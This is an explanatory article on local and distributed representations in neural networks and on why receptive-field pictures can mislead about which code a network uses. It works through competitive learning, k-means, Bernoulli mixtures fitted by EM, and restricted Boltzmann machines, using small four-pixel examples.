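# Local and Distributed Representations in Neural Networks, and How Receptive Fields Tell Them Apart

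## What local and distributed representations are

A neural network represents each input as a pattern of activity across many simple elements called units. In a local representation, a single unit stands for the whole input. In a distributed representation, many units are active together, each standing for some aspect of the input, and the same units are also active for other inputs. *Sparse coding* (Földiák and Endres, 2008) compares a local code to a computer keyboard, where each key, leaving aside Shift and Control, stands for one character. The computer then stores the character in ASCII, a distributed code of eight bits in which each bit is on for many different characters.

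The difference affects how one can interpret a trained network. One can read a local code by labelling each unit separately. In a distributed code, any group of units might carry meaning, as *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) points out, and $n$ units form $2^n$ groups. A common shortcut for telling which code a network has learned is to draw each unit's receptive field, the pattern of input that drives it, and judge from the pictures.

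### Units, weights and receptive fields

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, gives the usual description of a unit. It has an activity level, which is a single number. Connections run from unit to unit, and each connection has a weight, positive or negative. To get the activity of unit $j$, one multiplies the activity $y_i$ of every unit that feeds into it by the weight $w_{ji}$ of the connection, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold $\theta_j$:

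$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i - \theta_j$$

In the simplest version, the unit is on (activity 1) if $x_j$ is positive and off (activity 0) otherwise. Many networks use a smooth curve instead, such as $1/(1+e^{-x_j})$. Activity is then a matter of degree, and calling a unit "active" requires choosing a cut-off. Training changes the weights and thresholds, so what the network has learned is stored in them, while the activities change with every new input.

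Units usually come in layers. For images, the input layer has one unit per pixel, and the first hidden layer takes its input straight from the pixels.

The term "receptive field" is older than artificial neural networks. Spillmann (2014) recounts in *Receptive Fields of Visual Neurons* that Charles Sherrington introduced it in 1906 for touch, and that Keffer Hartline later applied it to vision, using it for the small area of a frog's retina where light excites one fibre of the optic nerve. In *Visual receptors and retinal interaction*, Hartline (1967) gave the size of that area as about a square millimetre and reported that the areas of different fibres overlap extensively.

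Hartline used "receptive field" to mean a region of the retina, but in work on artificial networks it more often means an image of a unit's weights. A unit in the first hidden layer has one weight for each pixel, so one can arrange the weights in the shape of the input image and see which pixels raise the unit's activation, which lower it and which have no effect. If all the weights outside some small area are close to zero, the unit has a confined receptive field.

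### Two questions about a code

In their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a neural network's representation local if the network uses one computing element for each entity. They call it distributed if a pattern of activity over many elements represents each entity, and each element helps to represent many entities.

That definition covers both how many units in a layer are active for one input and how many kinds of input activate one unit. The answer to both is "one" in a local representation and "many" in a distributed representation.

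It takes both questions to classify a code, as Spratling and Johnson (2004) show in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*. Suppose a layer contains two units with identical weights. They always switch on together, so a count of active units makes the code look distributed, although the second unit is only a spare copy of the first. Counting the inputs that activate a unit can mislead too. Neuroscientists call the extreme local case a grandmother cell, a neuron that responds to one's grandmother and nothing else, but even this cell would have to respond to a great many different views of her. An ASCII bit also responds to many things. What separates them is that the views are all of one kind and the characters are not, which is why the question above asks about kinds of input. A unit that fires for thousands of different handwritten sevens, and for no other digit, can belong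 to a perfectly good local code. (Real grandmother cells are hard to find. The so-called Jennifer Aniston neuron, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), also responded to pictures of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.)

If units are either on or off, the average share of units that an input turns on equals the average share of inputs that turn a unit on. To see why, consider a table with a row for each input, a column for each unit, and a tick in each cell where the unit is on. The average share of ticks in a row and the average share in a column both equal the total number of ticks divided by the number of cells. Földiák and Endres call the row figure sparseness and the column figure selectivity, and warn that the two can differ when activity is graded.

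A sparse distributed representation lies between the extremes, with each input activating several units but only a small share of the layer. Sparse representations still have a large capacity. With 100 on/off units, a local representation can distinguish 100 inputs. If each input activates exactly five of the 100 units, there are about 75 million possible patterns. If any number of units can be active, there are $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, which is far more than any dataset needs.

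The word "distributed" therefore covers a wide range of codes. In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, Feldman (1986) complained that his colleagues applied it to everything from codes in which all units take part in every concept to codes in which two units do, and concluded that the term was no longer useful. People still use it, so it is worth asking how many units take part in each concept when they do.

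### Four pixels, coded two ways

A small dataset illustrates the definitions. Each image is a row of four pixels. The left and right pairs are each either 10 or 01, independently of each other, so the four possible images are 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101.

One way to code the four images by hand is to use one whole-image unit for each. Each unit has a weight of +1 from every pixel that is on in its image, a weight of −1 from every pixel that is off, and a threshold of 1. The weighted sum is 2 for the unit's own image, 0 for the two images that share one half with it, and −2 for the opposite image, so the sum exceeds the threshold only for the unit's own image.

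The alternative is four half-image units: left-10, left-01, right-10 and right-01. The left-10 unit has a weight of +1 from the first pixel, −1 from the second and 0 from the other two, and its threshold is 0. It is on for 1010 and 1001.

| Image | Active whole-image unit | Active half-image units |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 | left-10, right-10 |
| 1001 | 1001 | left-10, right-01 |
| 0110 | 0110 | left-01, right-10 |
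| 0101 | 0101 | left-01, right-01 |

The whole-image code is local because each image activates one unit and each unit responds to one image. The half-image code is distributed because each image activates two units and each unit responds to two images. It isn't sparse, since half of the layer's units are active for each image.

Both codes need four units for this dataset, but for larger images the whole-image code needs many more units than the half-image code. With ten pairs instead of two, there are 1,024 possible images, so the whole-image code needs 1,024 units. The half-image code, in which each unit now represents a tenth of an image, needs 20.

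In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe drew much the same contrast using coloured shapes, an example that Olah (2023) discusses in a note also titled *Distributed Representations*. A network can have a unit for each combination of colour and shape, or it can have separate units for colours and shapes, so that an object activates one colour unit and one shape unit.

### The case for distributed codes, and its price

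Hinton and colleagues accepted that local codes are easier to understand and build. They argued for distributed codes mainly because of how these codes affect a network's ability to generalise, to keep working after it loses units, and to tell many inputs apart.

Their example of generalisation concerns apes. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a bit more likely that gorillas do. In a network with a distributed code this happens automatically. Learning the fact means changing the weights that lead out of the units active for "chimpanzee", and since many of the same units are active for "gorilla", the change affects gorillas as well. The four-pixel images behave the same way. Suppose a unit in the next layer learns to respond to 1010 by strengthening its connections from whichever units are on. Under the half-image code, 1001 and 0110 each share one active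 unit with 1010, so half of the new effect carries over to each of them, and none carries over to 0101. Under the whole-image code nothing carries over to any other image. (One can add machinery to a local code that spreads activity between similar units, and the 1986 chapter concedes that the line between the two kinds of system then gets hard to draw.)

Hinton and colleagues simulated damage to a network with 30 letter units, 20 intermediate units and 30 meaning units. Before the damage, the network had learned to produce the arbitrary meanings of 20 three-letter words and got them right 99.9% of the time. Removing any one intermediate unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words, whereas removing a unit from a local code would have lost one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact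 meaning of another word. They also damaged the network by adding noise to its connections and then retrained it on only some of the words. Performance also improved on the omitted words, although these had no systematic relation to the retrained ones. Hinton and colleagues regarded this recovery as a qualitative signature of a distributed code, because a network with a separate unit for each word would not show it.

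The simulation had as many intermediate units as words, so it is evidence about tolerance to damage but not about whether distributed representations need fewer units. Damage tolerance seems to be the weaker argument for distributed representations, because a local code can also achieve it by duplicating neurons. Feldman considered a brain that loses about 100,000 neurons a day and represents each concept with three or five neurons instead of one. He put the chance of losing two of a concept's copies in a lifetime at about one in ten million.

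The argument from numbers is stronger. Take the problem of recording where a dot lies in a plane, using $n$ on/off units. A local code divides the plane into $n$ small zones that don't overlap, with one unit per zone. The number of positions it can distinguish along a line is then proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, or to the $k$-th root of $n$ if the space has $k$ dimensions. Now make the zones large circles that overlap. The dot falls in many zones at once, and its code changes every time it crosses the edge of any of them. A line through the space crosses every zone whose centre is within one radius $r$ of it, which makes the accuracy $a$ follow

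$$a \propto n\, r^{k-1}$$

In six dimensions, doubling the radius of the zones makes the units together 32 times as accurate, even though each unit alone is less precise. Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding. It fails when several dots lie within about a zone's width of each other.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, make the counting argument for learning methods in general. Clustering, Gaussian mixtures, nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees need parameters in proportion to the number of input regions they distinguish. Sparse coding, autoencoders (networks that learn by reconstructing unlabelled data) and restricted Boltzmann machines (networks that learn by modelling the probabilities of unlabelled data) can distinguish a number of regions that grows exponentially with the number of units that may be active, because they reuse each parameter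 for many inputs that are not near neighbours.

A distributed code can lose information when two images are present together. If the half-image units are shown 1010 and 0101 at once, all four switch on. They also all switch on for the pair 1001 and 0110, so their activity doesn't indicate which halves belong together. This is known as the binding problem, and it doesn't arise with the whole-image units.

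A related limit applies even with one image at a time. Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to 1010 and 0101 but not to the other two images. Let its weights from left-10, left-01, right-10 and right-01 be $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its threshold $\theta$. Responding to 1010 and 0101 requires $a+c>\theta$ and $b+d>\theta$, which add up to $a+b+c+d>2\theta$. Not responding to the other two requires $a+d\le\theta$ and $b+c\le\theta$, which add up to $a+b+c+d\le 2\theta$, so no weights can meet both requirements. With input from the whole-image units, the task is trivial, since any set of images corresponds to a set of units. Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates learning as very fast with local codes, slow with dense codes, and fast with sparse codes, which still generalise well.

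### Local relative to what?

The half-image code is distributed as a representation of whole images, but local as a representation of halves, because each half has its own unit. The network is the same in both cases. Spratling and Johnson describe this arrangement, two groups of units with one active unit in each, and note that one can call it either two local representations or one distributed representation.

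Hinton wrote that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between the network and the terms of some language for describing its inputs, and that one can always invent a language in which the same network counts as local. He blamed much of the confusion in the field on this point. The distinction is still meaningful, but one has to choose the item being represented first. For a network trained on images, the obvious item is the whole image.

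Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on the scale at which it is examined. The 1986 chapter assumes that a brain or a large network has separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with a distributed code inside each module. The chapter calls such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". The half-image code is a small example of this division into modules, with one for each side of the image, but it uses a local code inside each module.

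Some recent writers use the terms differently. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses "distributed representation" for several neurons encoding one concept and "superposition" for one neuron encoding several. Researchers separately dispute whether a unit that looks selective really represents only one thing.

### The trap in the word "local", and the visual rule

"Local" can also mean confined to a small area, and a receptive field that is local in this sense tends to belong to a distributed code. The whole-image units of a local code have receptive fields that cover all four pixels, while the half-image units of a distributed code have receptive fields that cover only two. A reader who sees small patches in a figure and concludes that the code is local will usually be wrong.

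The published literature invites the mistake. Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2020), in *Brain-like approaches to unsupervised learning of hidden representations*, trained four kinds of network on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They describe the receptive fields of the restricted Boltzmann machine and the autoencoder as "highly localized" and, in the same sentence, as characteristic of distributed representations. Both statements make sense, but only if "localized" refers to the area of the image and "distributed" to the code. "Confined" is a safer word for the area. (Machine learning has further uses of "local" that concern neither. A local learning rule changes a weight using only the activity of the two units it connects, and local generalisation means predicting from nearby training examples.)

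Whether a code is local or distributed depends on whether a unit's receptive field matches a whole item or something that many items share. The field's size alone isn't a reliable guide either. In the dot example, the local code has small fields and the distributed code has large ones, because each item is a single point that a tiny field can cover completely.

In networks trained on images, local codes therefore tend to have receptive fields that look like whole typical inputs, called prototypes, while distributed codes tend to have receptive fields that look like parts, such as strokes shared by many digits. Ravichandran and colleagues state the claim about prototypes as a general observation about mixture models and competitive learning, in which units compete to account for each whole input. They use it to interpret their own pictures but don't test it separately.

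The four-pixel images show why it needs testing. If we lower the threshold of every whole-image unit from 1 to −1 and leave the weights alone, each unit responds to its own image and also to the two images that share a half with it. Each image then activates three units, and each unit responds to three images, so by both questions the code is now distributed. But the receptive fields are drawn from the weights, so they are still the same four pictures of whole images.

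## Why mixture models and competitive learning produce prototypes

One can often predict what a network's receptive fields will look like from how it learns. The prediction is simplest for competitive learning, which *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* (Mozer, 1990) describes as sorting inputs into mutually exclusive clusters, with one unit for each cluster. The units compete for every input and, in the basic version, only the winner changes its weights. Each unit's weights settle at the average of the inputs it wins. An average of similar images is itself a whole image, so the receptive field is a prototype.

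### Learning stops at the mean

Write an input as a list of pixel values $x$, and a unit's weights as a list $w$ of the same length. The winner is the unit with the smallest squared distance $\lVert x-w\rVert^2$, which is the sum over all pixels of the squared difference between pixel and weight. The winner then changes its weights by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(x - w)$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small positive number. If $\eta$ is 0.1, every weight moves a tenth of the way towards the value of its pixel. The losing units stay as they are.

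Choosing the nearest unit amounts to comparing the weighted sums of ordinary units. The squared distance expands to $\lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i w_i x_i + \lVert w\rVert^2$, and the first term is the same for every unit. The nearest unit is therefore the one with the largest value of $\sum_i w_i x_i - \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is a weighted sum minus a threshold.

Now suppose that a unit wins $N$ inputs whose mean is $m$. If $\eta$ is small, $w$ hardly moves during one pass through them, and the changes add up to

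$$\eta\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(x_n - w\right) = \eta N\,(m - w)$$

On average, each weight rises if it is below the mean value of its pixel and falls if it is above. The changes cancel only when $w = m$. Even then the weights jitter a little, because each input moves them toward itself. The jitter disappears if the learning rate shrinks to $1/n$ at the unit's $n$-th win, which makes $w$ exactly the mean of all the inputs the unit has won so far.

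Each unit learns a whole image because the winning unit's weights are the network's entire description of the input, and no other unit can correct a pixel they get wrong. A unit that learned only the crossbar of a handwritten seven would leave the stem unaccounted for. If units could add their contributions together, one could supply the crossbar and another the stem, but competition rules this out. The network must therefore store shared parts repeatedly, so ten units that win ten styles of seven will store ten crossbars.

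(The derivation assumes that losing units don't learn. Krotov and Hopfield's network of competing units also pushes a runner-up away from each input, so its weights need not be means.)

### The same result from k-means

K-means is a standard method for sorting data into $k$ clusters, and it does the same thing in larger steps. Bishop's textbook chapter *Mixture Models and EM* (2006) sets it out as follows. Choose $k$ starting prototypes $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$, for example $k$ random data points. Assign every data point to its nearest prototype. Then move each prototype to the mean of the points assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. The aim is to minimise the total squared error

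$$J = \sum_n \sum_k r_{nk}\,\lVert x_n - \mu_k\rVert^2$$

where $r_{nk}$ is 1 if point $n$ belongs to prototype $k$ and 0 otherwise. With the assignments fixed, the best $\mu_k$ is the one that makes the derivative zero, which requires $\sum_n r_{nk}(x_n-\mu_k)=0$. The solution is the mean of the assigned points. Neither step can increase $J$, so the procedure has to come to rest.

*Convergence Properties of the K-Means Algorithms* (Bottou and Bengio, 1994) shows that the winner-take-all rule is gradient descent on this error, taken one input at a time. For an endless stream of new inputs, Dasgupta, Mahajan and So (2022) proved in *Convergence of online k-means* that, under some conditions on the data and the learning rates, the weights approach a state in which the weights of every unit that wins any inputs equal the mean of those inputs. They could not confirm that the simple $1/n$ schedule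 meets those conditions. Under that schedule, a unit's weights are the average of every input it has ever won, including early ones that other units now win, so they can differ from the mean of the inputs it currently wins. Their proof does cover a modified version of the schedule that corrects for this difference.

The algorithm can converge without finding the best prototypes. Bottou and Bengio fitted six prototypes to measurements of 150 iris flowers from many random starting points, and the final squared error ranged from 3,300 to 5,800. The starting points caused this spread, since different versions of the algorithm did about equally well on average. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce different prototypes, although each prototype is still a mean of training examples.

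### Mixture models and expectation-maximisation

A mixture model derives the mean from a probabilistic account of the data. It assumes that exactly one of several components generated each input, but which one is unknown. For black-and-white images, the usual choice is a mixture of Bernoulli components, in which component $k$ turns pixel $d$ on with probability $\theta_{kd}$, independently of the other pixels. *Learning Mixtures of Bernoulli Templates by Two-Round EM* (2013) describes each component as a binary template and each example as a copy of a template with some elements flipped by random noise.

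If component $k$ generates a share $\pi_k$ of all images, the probability of an image $x$ is

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_d \theta_{kd}^{\,x_d}\,(1-\theta_{kd})^{1-x_d}$$

The exponents select $\theta_{kd}$ if the pixel is on and $1-\theta_{kd}$ if it is off. A component for MNIST has 784 probabilities $\theta_{kd}$, one per pixel, which form a greyscale image when arranged in the shape of the input.

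Fitting the model would be easy if we knew which component generated each image, because each $\theta_{kd}$ would then be the fraction of component $k$'s images in which pixel $d$ is on. Without those assignments, we can fit the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, one holds the components fixed and works out how likely each is to have generated image $n$. Bayes' rule gives

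$$r_{nk} = \frac{\pi_k\, p(x_n \mid \theta_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x_n \mid \theta_j)}$$

This number is the responsibility of component $k$ for image $n$. The responsibilities for one image add up to 1, so a component can gain responsibility only if others lose it.

In the maximisation step, one holds the responsibilities fixed and improves the components. For a single pixel, this means choosing $\theta_{kd}$ to maximise $\sum_n r_{nk}\left[x_{nd}\log\theta_{kd} + (1-x_{nd})\log(1-\theta_{kd})\right]$. Setting the derivative to zero and rearranging gives

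$$\theta_{kd} = \frac{\sum_n r_{nk}\, x_{nd}}{\sum_n r_{nk}}$$

This is again an average of the inputs, but weighted by the component's responsibility for each input. The share $\pi_k$ becomes the component's average responsibility. The expectation step then repeats with the new values. If every responsibility were 0 or 1, the formula for $\theta_{kd}$ would be the k-means formula.

A tutorial from the University of Toronto uses such a mixture to predict the bottom half of a handwritten digit from the top half. The top half determines how probable each component is, and the components then supply the missing pixels. This works because each component describes an entire digit, whereas one that described only an upper loop could not predict the lower half.

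"Entire" here means all of the component's input. Larsson (2017), in *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, fitted Bernoulli mixtures to six-by-six-pixel patches of digit images and obtained a dictionary of edge-like pieces. Each piece is a prototype of a whole patch but only part of a digit. Before predicting what the units' receptive fields will look like, one therefore has to check how much of the image each unit receives.

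### Four competing units, then two

When four units learn the four-pixel images 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101, the best solution gives each unit one image. The mean of one image is the image itself, so the weights become (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and so on, and the squared error is zero. These weights match those of the whole-image units built by hand earlier, except that pixels that are off get a weight of 0 instead of −1.

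With two units, each has to cover several images, and the result depends on how they divide them.

| First unit wins | Second unit wins | First unit's weights | Second unit's weights | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010, 1001 | 0110, 0101 | (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 1010, 0110 | 1001, 0101 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 1010 | 1001, 0110, 0101 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.33, 0.67, 0.33, 0.67) | 2.67 |
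| 1010, 0101 | 1001, 0110 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 |

The best divisions are the first two, which sort the images by one half and ignore the other. In the first division, both of the first unit's images begin with 10, so the left half of their average is sharp. Their right halves differ, so the right half of the average is grey. The average looks like a part, the left-hand 10, on a grey background. But the code is local, because each image activates exactly one unit.

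EM finds the same weights. Suppose two equally common Bernoulli components start at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5). For 1010, the last two pixels are equally likely under both components, but the first two make the pattern 81 times as likely under the first component as under the second. The first component's responsibility for 1010 is therefore 81/82, or about 0.988, and it is the same for 1001. The maximisation step then raises that component's first probability from 0.9 to 0.988. Another round raises it to 0.9998, while the last two probabilities stay at 0.5.

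A prototype can look just like a part once the average image is subtracted from the data, which is a routine step before training. Here the average image is 0.5 everywhere, so the subtraction changes the first unit's weights to (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) and makes the grey ground blank. The left-10 unit in the hand-built distributed code had weights of (1, −1, 0, 0), which give the same picture at twice the contrast. The two units also respond to the same two images. However, another unit is always active alongside the distributed one, which a picture of a single unit cannot show.

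So competition produces recognisable wholes only if there are enough units for the variety in the data. With too few, each unit averages away whatever varies among its inputs. The weights show where this has happened. An on/off pixel with mean $m$ over a unit's images adds $m(1-m)$ to the squared error per image, which is zero when the pixel is the same in all the images and greatest when it is on in half of them. In the first row of the table, the grey pixels account for all of the error of 2.

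### Letter pairs, dots and lines

David Rumelhart and David Zipser ran into the same effect in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, a 1985 paper that Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) reprinted in *Parallel Distributed Processing*. Their inputs are patterns of lines that are on ($c_i=1$) or off ($c_i=0$). The unit with the largest weighted sum wins, and changes its weights by

$$\Delta w_i = g\left(\frac{c_i}{n} - w_i\right)$$

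where $g$ is the learning rate and $n$ is the number of lines that are on. This is the winner-take-all rule with the input scaled to add up to 1. A unit's weights also add up to 1, and the rule keeps it that way, so a unit can strengthen some connections only by weakening others. If all patterns have the same number of active lines, learning balances when each weight is $1/n$ times the probability that its line is on when the unit wins. The weights are again the mean image, only fainter.

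In one experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser presented the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB on a grid of 7 by 14 input units. Like the four-pixel images, the pairs have two positions that vary independently. When two units competed, each came to detect one letter in one position. In some runs one unit responded to AA and AB and the other to BA and BB, while in other runs they divided the pairs by the second letter. Each unit still had weight on the other position, but that weight favoured neither A nor B. With four units, each came to respond to one whole pair.

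They then used eight pairs, with A or B in the first position and A, B, C or D in the second. Two units always sorted the pairs by the first letter, and four units always sorted them by the second. Whether the units appeared to detect the first or second letter therefore depended on how many units there were. This suggests checking a part-like picture from a competitive network by training the network again with more units. If averaging made the picture look part-like, the grey areas should become detailed and the picture should show a whole pattern.

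Sometimes the average resembles none of the inputs. In another experiment, each input was one of the 24 pairs of neighbouring dots on a 4 by 4 grid. After 400 presentations, two units had typically divided the grid into halves, each responding to the pairs on its own side. Each unit's receptive field was then a patch covering half the grid, although each input had only two dots on.

The inputs that one unit wins also don't have to belong together in any sense that matters to a person. Rumelhart and Zipser hoped that two units would separate the six horizontal lines of a 6 by 6 grid from the six vertical ones. Each unit won three horizontal and three vertical lines, so its mean image is a lattice of crossing lines. The rule groups inputs only by how much they overlap, and a horizontal line shares a pixel with every vertical line but none with another horizontal line. Sorting by direction would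 also be worse on the k-means measure, with a total squared error of 60 compared with 54 for the mixed groups. For digits, a prototype may likewise average a four with a nine if their strokes fall in the same places.

### Soft competition

Many networks replace the single winner with graded activity. The usual way to do this is the softmax function, which turns a score $s_k$ for each unit into an activity

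$$y_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The activities are all positive and add up to 1, so a unit whose score is well above the others has an activity close to 1. Each unit's weight vector $w_k$ then moves toward the input $x$ in proportion to the unit's activity $y_k$, by $\eta\,y_k(x-w_k)$, and settles at the activity-weighted mean of the inputs.

The responsibilities in EM are a softmax too. For a mixture of equally common Gaussians with means $\mu_k$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the score is $-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. A large variance makes the competition soft. As the variance shrinks to zero, the nearest component takes all the responsibility, and *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) notes that EM then becomes k-means.

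Softness blurs prototypes even when there are enough units. Fit four such components to the four-pixel images, starting with one at each image and keeping the variance fixed. By symmetry, the component for 1010 always has weights of the form $(p,\,1-p,\,p,\,1-p)$, and EM comes to rest when

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p-1)/\sigma^2}}$$

With a variance of 0.25, $p$ is about 0.98, so the picture is nearly clean, and the right unit has an activity of 0.96. With a variance of 0.4, $p$ falls to 0.86 and the right unit's activity falls to 0.73. At 0.5 or above, the only solution is $p=0.5$. All four units then have the same uniform grey picture and respond equally to every image, so the code no longer distinguishes the images.

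When two units in a mixture model each have an activity of 0.5, the two components are equally likely to have generated the whole image, rather than half of it each. Larsson contrasts this with the restricted Boltzmann machine, where each hidden unit represents one of several aspects that are present together. Graded activity alone is therefore not a reason to expect units to represent parts.

Some networks that look quite unlike mixture models also correspond to them. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman, 2024) describes a brain-inspired network in which the units within each group compete through a softmax. The paper shows that computing the network's activities and updating its connections are equivalent to the two steps of EM for a mixture of discrete variables.

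### Units that never win

The winner-take-all rule changes a unit only when it wins, so a unit that starts far from all the data may never learn. Dasgupta and colleagues derive the slope of the k-means error for each unit as the share of inputs that the unit wins, multiplied by the difference between its weights and the mean of those inputs. If a unit wins no inputs, the slope is zero and its receptive field stays as it started, which is usually random noise.

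An idle unit also affects the other units. Suppose that three of four units have settled at (1, 0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0.5, 0.5), and the fourth is stuck at (1, 1, 1, 1). The third unit is at a squared distance of 0.5 from both 0110 and 0101, while the fourth is at a squared distance of 2 from every image, so it never wins. The third unit therefore continues to cover two images, and its half-grey receptive field still looks like a part, even though the layer has enough units to give each image its own.

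Rumelhart and Zipser met this problem with their letters, which left much of the input grid permanently off. They first tried letting losing units learn as well, at about a tenth of the winner's rate, so that a unit that never wins drifts towards the average of all the data until it is close enough to win some inputs. They also tried adjusting each unit's sensitivity so that winning became easier after every loss and harder after every win. Both methods brought the idle units into use, with similar results.

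If losing units also learn, the pictures of their weights show faint traces of the inputs they lose. Suppose four units each win a quarter of the inputs, and losers learn at a tenth of the winner's rate. Each unit's weights then settle at a blend of inputs, and the ones it loses make up 0.075/0.325, or about 23%, of that blend. On the four-pixel images, the unit for 1010 ends up with weights of about (0.85, 0.15, 0.85, 0.15).

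The opposite failure is a unit that wins only one training image and copies it. Bishop's chapter describes a severe form in Gaussian mixtures whose variances are free to change. If a component's mean lands exactly on a data point, shrinking its variance towards zero raises the likelihood without limit, so maximizing the likelihood can collapse the component onto that point. The likelihood of a Bernoulli mixture is bounded, because the probability of a binary image never exceeds 1, but a component can still end up fitting only one image. Its receptive field is then the sharpest in the layer, but it represents that one image rather than a typical example.

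## When distributed models produce parts, and when their weights are unreadable

In a distributed model, several units describe each input together, so no single unit has to account for all of it. One would therefore expect distributed models to learn parts, whereas competitive models learn prototypes.

This prediction is weaker than the one for competitive learning. Competition pulls each unit's weights towards a mean of whole inputs, whereas units that share the work of representing an input can learn parts but don't have to. They may instead learn weight images that have no clear meaning individually, or start to compete and learn prototypes. The restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) can do any of these, so it is useful for studying what determines the outcome.

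### The restricted Boltzmann machine

An RBM has a visible layer, which holds the image, and a hidden layer, which represents it. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. In the simplest version all units are on (1) or off (0). Each joint state of the pixels $v$ and the hidden units $h$ has an energy

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ji}\,v_i h_j - \sum_i b_i v_i + \sum_j \theta_j h_j$$

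where $w_{ji}$ is the weight between pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$, $b_i$ is a bias that makes pixel $i$ more likely to be on, and $\theta_j$ is the hidden unit's threshold. The probability of a state is proportional to $e^{-E}$, so a state is probable if units with positive connections are on together.

Given an image, hidden unit $j$ is on with probability

$$P(h_j=1\mid v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_i w_{ji}v_i-\theta_j\right)}}$$

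This is the smooth activation curve of an ordinary unit, except that its output is a probability. The formula doesn't include the other hidden units. Hinton points out in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* that the hidden units are independent of each other once the image is known, which makes it easy to work out their states. The components of a mixture, by contrast, compete for each image.

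The same weights also connect the hidden layer back to the pixels, so a unit's weight image shows both what turns the unit on and what it adds to an image when it is on.

Training adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable. The gradient for one weight is

$$\Delta w_{ji} \propto \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{model}}$$

where the angle brackets are averages over the training images and over images that the RBM generates. Learning stops when pixel $i$ and unit $j$ are on together equally often in both. In competitive learning, the stopping condition directly made each unit's weights a mean image. Here it only requires all the units together to get the statistics right.

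### Multiplying constraints

The probability of an image is the sum over all the hidden states that could accompany it. Because hidden units don't connect to each other, this sum splits into one factor per hidden unit:

$$p(v) \propto e^{\sum_i b_i v_i}\,\prod_j\left(1+e^{\sum_i w_{ji}v_i-\theta_j}\right)$$

*Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Montúfar, 2018) shows that if the biases are divided among an RBM's factors, each factor is a mixture of two templates, one for when its hidden unit is on and one for when it is off. The RBM multiplies these mixtures together.

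A mixture model adds the weighted probabilities from its components, so an image is probable if any one component gives it a high probability. In a product, one very low factor is enough to make an image improbable. *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) argues that products suit data that satisfy many simple constraints at once, because each factor can enforce one constraint while the other factors enforce the rest.

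The four-pixel images 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101 satisfy two such constraints, since each half must be either 10 or 01. An RBM with two hidden units can enforce both. Let the units have weights of (10, −10, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10, −10) and thresholds of 0, and let the pixels have biases of (−5, 5, −5, 5). The factor for the left half, with its share of the biases, is

$$e^{-5(v_1-v_2)}\left(1+e^{10(v_1-v_2)}\right) = e^{5(v_1-v_2)}+e^{-5(v_1-v_2)}$$

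It equals about 148 if the left half is 10 or 01, and 2 if it is 00 or 11. The right half works the same way. An image with one wrong half, such as 1011, is therefore 74 times less probable than a correct image. Together, the four correct images receive 97% of the probability. The two-component mixture fitted earlier, with its half-grey templates, gives them only 50%.

The image 1010 turns on both hidden units, 1001 only the left one, 0110 only the right one, and 0101 neither. The code is distributed, and each weight image shows half an image, as predicted.

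This network still has whole-image templates. Montúfar notes that an RBM is also a mixture, with one template for each joint state of the hidden layer. For example, adding the biases to the weights of both units gives (5, −5, 5, −5), the template for 1010. In an RBM, a whole image therefore belongs to a combination of units, and a single unit's weights are what that unit adds to the template of every combination it joins.

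### How many inputs the units can tell apart

The counting argument of Bengio and colleagues implies that $M$ units can separate the inputs into at most $M$ regions if exactly one unit is active at a time, but into up to $2^M$ if each can be on or off independently.

The dimension of the input limits this number. Each hidden unit of an RBM divides the input space with a flat boundary, on one side of which it is more likely to be on than off. In a plane, three straight lines create at most seven regions, so one of the eight patterns of three units never occurs. Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, give the general limit for $M$ units as

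$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{M}{i}$$

where $d$ is at most the number of inputs or the number of units, whichever is smaller. With 100 units and 10 inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion regions. That is far below $2^{100}$, but also far above the 100 regions of a local code. With at least as many inputs as units, the limit can reach $2^M$.

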